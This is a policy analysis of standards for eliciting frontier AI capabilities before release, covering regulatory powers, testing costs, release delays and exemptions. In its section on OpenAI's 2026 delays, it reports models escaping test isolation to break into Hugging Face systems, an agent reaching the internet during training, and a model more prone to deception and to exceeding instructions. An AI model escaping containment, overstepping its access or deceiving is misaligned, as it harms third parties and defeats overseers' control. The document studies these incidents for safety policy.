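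Independence is another concern. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and tokens. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. It also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is the most serious for a minimum standard, because a voluntary evaluator can publish a criticism but cannot make a developer withdraw a rule-out claim, and the developer can decline to invite the evaluator back.

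### Legal powers in the European Union

Only a government can compel a developer to open its records. Existing and upcoming rules differ widely in what they require.

| Rule | Status | Elicitation requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and the Code | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | State-of-the-art evaluation under the Act; at least state-of-the-art elicitation for signatories of the Code |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | None, but developers must follow their own published frameworks |
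| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | None |
| US framework for pre-release evaluation | Almost entirely secret | Unknown |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None announced |

The AI Office has the strongest powers. It can demand documents from a provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or supplying misleading information.

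In a dispute about elicitation, the Office could request the configuration log, see that the developer had ignored a well-known scaffold, and ask experts to run the model with that scaffold. Any fine would be for breaching the Act, because the Code is voluntary, but the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets the amount. It is unclear whether the Office has used any of these powers in a case about elicitation, and its small evaluation unit could investigate only a few cases in depth.

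### State and federal rules in the United States

California's law requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside evaluators. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, but the law does not specify how they should elicit capabilities. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

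A company's own promise can therefore become a legal duty. OpenAI promises "state-of-the-art evaluations" in its legal framework, so California could in principle penalise it for tests that clearly fell short of that. A developer that promised only reasonable effort would be much harder to challenge. Developers may also change their frameworks if they publish the new version with a justification, so the law discourages breaking a promise but not making a weaker one.

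The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them. This would have given inspectors a much better record, though it would not have set a minimum level of elicitation. Before signing the bill in December 2025, the governor agreed with the legislature to replace much of its text with rules modelled on California's. The amended law creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

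The federal government has a framework for deciding which frontier models companies can release, but outsiders do not know what it requires. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain it. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government released 132 pages in September 2026, with almost everything of substance redacted. The framework may contain a detailed elicitation standard or none at all. Even if the standard were good, outside researchers could not tell whether it had become outdated while it remained secret.

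Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic, which signed it. Detailed audit terms could require companies to keep configuration logs, register their plans and let auditors read transcripts. Without such terms, a company could satisfy the Accord with an audit that doesn't cover elicitation.

OpenAI already presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible, although the assessments initially cover alignment and safeguards.

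### Why correct records can accompany a wrong score

Confirming that testers took the required steps is mostly clerical, but deciding whether those steps were enough requires estimating a score that nobody has measured. Two cases of successful re-elicitation show how much the difficulty of that estimate varies.

In Meta's original test of GPT-4 Turbo, the model lacked tools and space to reason. An experienced inspector could have seen this from the test instructions, without knowing how much the Naptime scaffold would later improve the results. Inspection works well when testers have left out something that specialists already know is useful.

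The CORE-Bench result would have been much harder to predict. Opus 4.1 had done better with the standard scaffold than with Claude Code, so an inspector reading the log of the Opus 4.5 test would have seen good evidence for using the standard scaffold again, and only an experiment could have revealed the gap.

An inspector can more easily show that elicitation was inadequate than that it was adequate. The records cannot support certifying that elicitation was adequate. An inspector could more honestly certify that the developer followed its registered plan, corrected the faults found in the transcripts and tried the methods that specialists expected to help.

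Inspection would be considerably stronger if inspectors could request a few further experiments before release. METR's review of gpt-oss worked somewhat like this, since OpenAI changed its training in response to specific criticism. In the CORE-Bench case, an inspector who asked for one run in each major commercial scaffold would have found the gap with little extra work. If a developer refused such a request or had no time for it, a regulator could decline to accept the rule-out claim and treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

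## Release delays and compliance burden

A minimum standard requires developers to do more work before release, and a developer could object that this work delays public access to useful models for too little benefit. The objection depends on four premises: more elicitation takes more calendar time; that time delays the release; the developer loses users, revenue or its lead over rivals by releasing later; and the extra information doesn't justify the delay.

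When OpenAI proposed shared limits on AI capabilities in late November, it argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, and said its own pause in training and evaluation had hurt its competitive position (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) warned against federal rules that entrench large companies or drive innovation overseas.

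But Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, supports mandatory testing and independent assessment. He writes that if developers cannot meet certain safety bars without slowing capability growth, those bars should take priority. So he disagrees with stricter regulators mainly about which developers the rules should cover.

### What the testing costs

With a limit of 50 million tokens, a hacking run cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's most expensive challenges cost nearly $100 per run. At AISI's average price, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000. Testers who ran the whole set ten times while improving their scaffold, and once more for the final score, would spend about $55,000.

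Staff and human trials are harder to price. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a sequence of steps from an attack, some with the model's help and some without. The Frontier Model Forum calls such studies "extremely resource intensive" but gives no figure. The table therefore combines AISI's price with assumed costs: $1,500 a day per engineer or expert, $50 an hour per participant, and $200,000 for the trial's laboratory space and supervision.

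| Item | Amount of work | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hacking runs | 5,500 runs at $10 | $55,000 | 7% |
| Engineers | 8 people for 20 days | $240,000 | 31% |
| Subject experts | 10 people for 5 days | $75,000 | 10% |
| Human trial | 100 people for 40 hours, plus laboratory and supervision | $400,000 | 52% |
| Total | | $770,000 | 100% |

People account for 93% of this total. Even without the human trial, the engineers would cost more than four times as much as the computing. A developer that caps tokens to save money is therefore cutting back on one of the cheapest parts of the test.

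Longer runs could make computing the largest cost. One model used up to a billion tokens on the MirrorCode test, 20 times AISI's limit. If costs rose in proportion, 5,500 runs of that length would cost $1.1 million. Fine-tuning could have the same effect, since OpenAI assumed that an attacker fine-tuning gpt-oss would have a seven-figure computing budget.

AISI warns that, on hard tasks, even modest further gains require exponentially larger token budgets. In AISI's example, each doubling of the budget adds about 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, another 20 points would take about 13 times as many tokens, and one pass through the test would cost $65,000 instead of $5,000.

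A $770,000 assessment costs less than 1% as much as a $100 million training run, but a developer may have to pay for parts of it several times a year. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that makes a deliberate change serious enough to require a new report must finish a full assessment before offering the changed model. Six such changes a year would cost $4.6 million if the developer repeated everything, but it may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, so the real cost should be lower.

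The Forum suggests running human trials periodically rather than for every model, then applying the results to representative models. This would remove the largest part of the compliance burden from most releases. But a trial with an older model cannot show how much a new ability, such as guiding laboratory work from images, would help a novice.

### When testing holds up a release

Doubling the amount of testing does not necessarily double the time it takes, because testers can run hundreds of attempts at once and prepare their tasks on an older model. However, they still have to read the results of one round of elicitation before they can plan the next.

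The remaining time delays a release only if testing finishes after everything else. A developer also has to build safeguards, prepare the product and write documentation. If testing ends *t* days after the final version of the model is ready, and all other work ends after *w* days, testing delays the release by:

max(0, *t* − *w*) days

If testing runs alongside other work that takes 15 days, a 10-day test causes no delay. Extending the test by ten days, to 20, delays the release by five days.

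Before OpenAI releases a model publicly, its employees use the model in their ordinary work, and the company considers what it learns from this when deciding whether to release it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. Testers could continue capability elicitation during this internal use.

Testing is harder to overlap with other work if it has to come before internal use or further training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A check at that point can delay the model itself, which leaves product teams with less to do in the meantime. However, it also protects against dangers that arise inside the company better than a test just before release can.

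### What delayed OpenAI's releases in 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out requirements that the company tightened after a model escaped its isolation in July. Besides capability tests, the requirements include isolating models during training, monitoring what they do, testing their alignment, and reviewing both the model and its safeguards before each new stage. 日本時事新聞 reported that the company may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short. A delay under these rules could therefore have little to do with capability elicitation.

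OpenAI's delays in 2026 had several causes.

| When | What the delay affected | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| June | Release of GPT-5.6 | The US government asked for a staggered release |
| August | Training of the newest model planned for release, and OpenAI's largest planned run | A model had escaped its isolation, and Astra might have reached the Critical level |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | An agent had reached the internet during training |
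| October | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests |

Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the June request concerned security and that the government wanted to approve access customer by customer. The August pause followed the July escape and preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems.

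None of these delays happened because testers needed more time to raise a capability score. But companies seldom announce release dates far in advance, so the public would probably not know if a launch slipped by a week for this reason.

Elicitation can also cause a delay if a model escapes the test environment. In the July incident, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet during an internal hacking evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test that draws out a model's full hacking ability needs isolation strong enough to contain that ability, or it may cause an incident that stops other work, including later tests. OpenAI's September pause stopped both evaluation and training for 11 days.

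GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a delay caused by bad results. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The system card for the next version is dated 17 November (OpenAI, 2026, *GPT-6.2 System Card*). If GPT-6.2 counts as the replacement, it arrived 17 to 47 days later than GPT-6.1 would have, depending on which day in October GPT-6.1 was due.

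Counting those weeks as a burden of testing would be misleading, even though testing revealed the problem, because OpenAI could have avoided the delay only by releasing a model it considered unfit. Time spent running a test is a burden whatever the result, but time spent responding to a bad result is wasted only if the result is wrong.

Stronger capability elicitation would cause both kinds of delay. Suppose a new standard adds five days of testing and raises the chance that testers find a model above a threshold from 10% to 20%. If stronger safeguards take 40 days to build, the expected delay grows by nine days:

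5 + (0.20 − 0.10) × 40 = 9 days

Five of those days are spent on testing. The other four are the average time spent protecting models that a weaker test would have wrongly passed. Some of those four days would be wasted if the stronger test overstated the risk, for example because fine-tuning taught the model a skill that no realistic attacker could have taught it.

### What a later release costs

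A developer that waits while its rivals release may lose customers. If all developers must wait equally long, their competitive positions stay roughly the same, which is a reason to prefer a shared rule to a voluntary one. Some customers may prefer slower releases. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that large companies already favour suppliers with disciplined testing, so a government review framework could speed up purchases from them. His prediction concerns business customers, and consumers may be less patient.

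A delay can also make the public less safe. Lehane cites a "defenders window", a limited period in which advanced models can help people repair critical systems before attackers have similar tools. If a model can find software flaws, defenders go without it while testing continues. A developer can reduce this risk by giving vetted defenders access first, as OpenAI does through its Daybreak programme, while it tests the version for everyone else.

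Whether the information from a test is worth the wait depends on how likely it is to change the decision. Let *p* be the probability that the rule-out claim is false, *q* the chance that the extra testing would reveal this, and *H* the expected harm that the developer would prevent by finding out before release. If the testing costs *K* and delays the release by *n* days at a cost of *D* per day, it is worth doing when:

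*pqH* > *K* + *nD*

Suppose the testing costs $770,000 and delays release by ten days at $5 million a day, for a total of about $51 million. With *p* at 5% and *q* at 50%, the testing is worthwhile if *H* exceeds about $2 billion. *H* would reach that threshold if releasing the model without adequate safeguards raised the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by only 0.2 percentage points.

If the model is instead so far below the threshold that *p* is 0.1%, *H* would have to exceed about $100 billion, which means raising the probability of the same catastrophe by ten percentage points. Ten more days of testing can therefore be worthwhile for one model but not for another, which is a good argument against a uniform minimum.

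Nearly all of the $51 million comes from the delay, so developers should worry more about calendar time than about the price of tests. The estimated daily cost of delay may be too high, because many customers will keep paying for the previous model while they wait. Since the developer bears most of the cost of waiting but other people would suffer most of any harm from inadequate testing, releasing sooner could be bad for the public even if the developer honestly judged that waiting wasn't worth it for itself.

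### Ways to reduce the burden

The Code has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer of such a model does not have to use outside evaluators, offer them free access after release, or produce the six-monthly report. It must still assess the model before release and explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies.

The exemption can fail because poor elicitation can make a more capable model look less capable. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 seemed weaker than the older Opus 4.1 in the standard scaffold but was far stronger in Claude Code. CORE-Bench doesn't measure a dangerous skill, but the same mistake in a hacking test could exempt a model that most needs outside testing. Before using the exemption, a developer should compare the models with each running in its best scaffold.

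The Code helps small and medium-sized companies mainly with paperwork. They may give the AI Office less detailed reports, to the extent their size requires, and can ask it for support with monitoring after release. The Code does not explicitly lower the standard of elicitation for them, which makes sense because a model's dangers do not depend on the size of its developer. But less detailed reports make it harder for the Office to notice a poor scaffold or a low token limit. Shared testing infrastructure, which the Code encourages, would save small companies money without making their reports less informative.

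Developers can also move work away from the launch by testing earlier checkpoints. The Forum says this may reduce the total burden and give developers more time to plan safeguards. However, it also says that predicting a finished model's abilities from early checkpoints is difficult, and that a benchmark may reveal little about a model before fine-tuning. Early testing is safest as preparation. Testers can use it to build tasks, fix their software and find promising scaffolds, but they still need to measure the final model.

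The calculation about the value of testing implies that models further from the threshold need less testing. The Forum describes a sequence that starts with automated comparisons between models. If these leave doubt, testers check whether the model has abilities that experts consider bottlenecks in an attack, and they simulate larger parts of the attack only if no clear bottleneck remains. A model far behind the frontier may need only the automated comparison.

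This approach relies on a cheap test to decide whether an expensive one is necessary. GPT-4 Turbo's results on memory flaws showed that a very low score can be far below what a model can do. The initial check should therefore use a strong scaffold and a large token budget, which is affordable if one pass costs about $5,000. The Forum also reports that many developers may set triggers in advance for a fuller assessment, such as a certain increase in performance or a period of time, however far the model appears to be from a threshold. These triggers limit how long a mistake in the initial check can go uncorrected.

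The last option is to release the model to a few users while testing continues. The Forum says that some developers may install safeguards designed for the worst plausible test result, then finish detailed assessments during a limited release to trusted partners or under low usage limits. This lets some customers start sooner without the developer relying on an unfinished rule-out claim. The Code counts staged access as a safety measure but still requires a full assessment before a model enters the market. It lets a developer acting in good faith deliver its full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report, but this extension does not apply to the testing itself.

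Staged release works best for risks that grow gradually. The Forum points out that being able to reverse a release is little help if severe harm comes suddenly. Limited access also does little against a sophisticated attacker who can steal the weights. And once customers have built products on a model, the developer may find it harder to act on a bad test result than before the release.

### Small developers, open weights and rivals outside the rule

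A fixed set of tests is a greater burden on small developers. The $770,000 in the example is 0.8% of the cost of a $100 million training run but 7.7% of a $10 million one. Lehane wants frontier rules to apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, which would spare most small companies. The threshold should depend on what a model can do, as he also proposes, because a small company that builds a frontier model creates the same risk as a large one. Developers near the threshold would still need a cheap initial test to find out whether the rules apply to them.

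A required delay may seem especially unfair to developers that publish their weights, since much of an open model's value comes from letting anyone use and modify it. Lehane argues that frontier safety rules should not become a way of regulating open weights, and notes that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. That is a good reason to exempt weak models but not capable ones, because published weights cannot be taken back, whereas a developer that waits two weeks too long can still publish.

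A developer could offer the model through its own servers first and publish the weights later, an option the Code mentions. Outsiders would have time to find better prompts and scaffolds while the developer could still restrict access. But users of a hosted model usually cannot fine-tune it freely, so this period would reveal little about what someone could do with the weights, and the developer would have to test that itself.

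The objection about rivals is strongest when the rule does not cover some of them. A ten-day delay gives such a rival ten days to catch up, but the delay does not necessarily add up across releases. If the developer keeps training its next model during the tests, every model comes out ten days late and a six-month lead shrinks by ten days in total. If the rule also pauses training, four releases a year could set the developer back 40 days each year, and the lead would disappear in about four and a half years even if the rival never sped up. A regulator worried about foreign competitors should therefore be more cautious about pausing training than about requiring tests before release.

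OpenAI has said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Relaxing some safeguards would arguably be reasonable in that situation, because attackers could use the other system instead. But a rival's release doesn't justify weaker elicitation. It doesn't change what OpenAI's model can do, and OpenAI would need an accurate measurement to know whether its model added to the danger.
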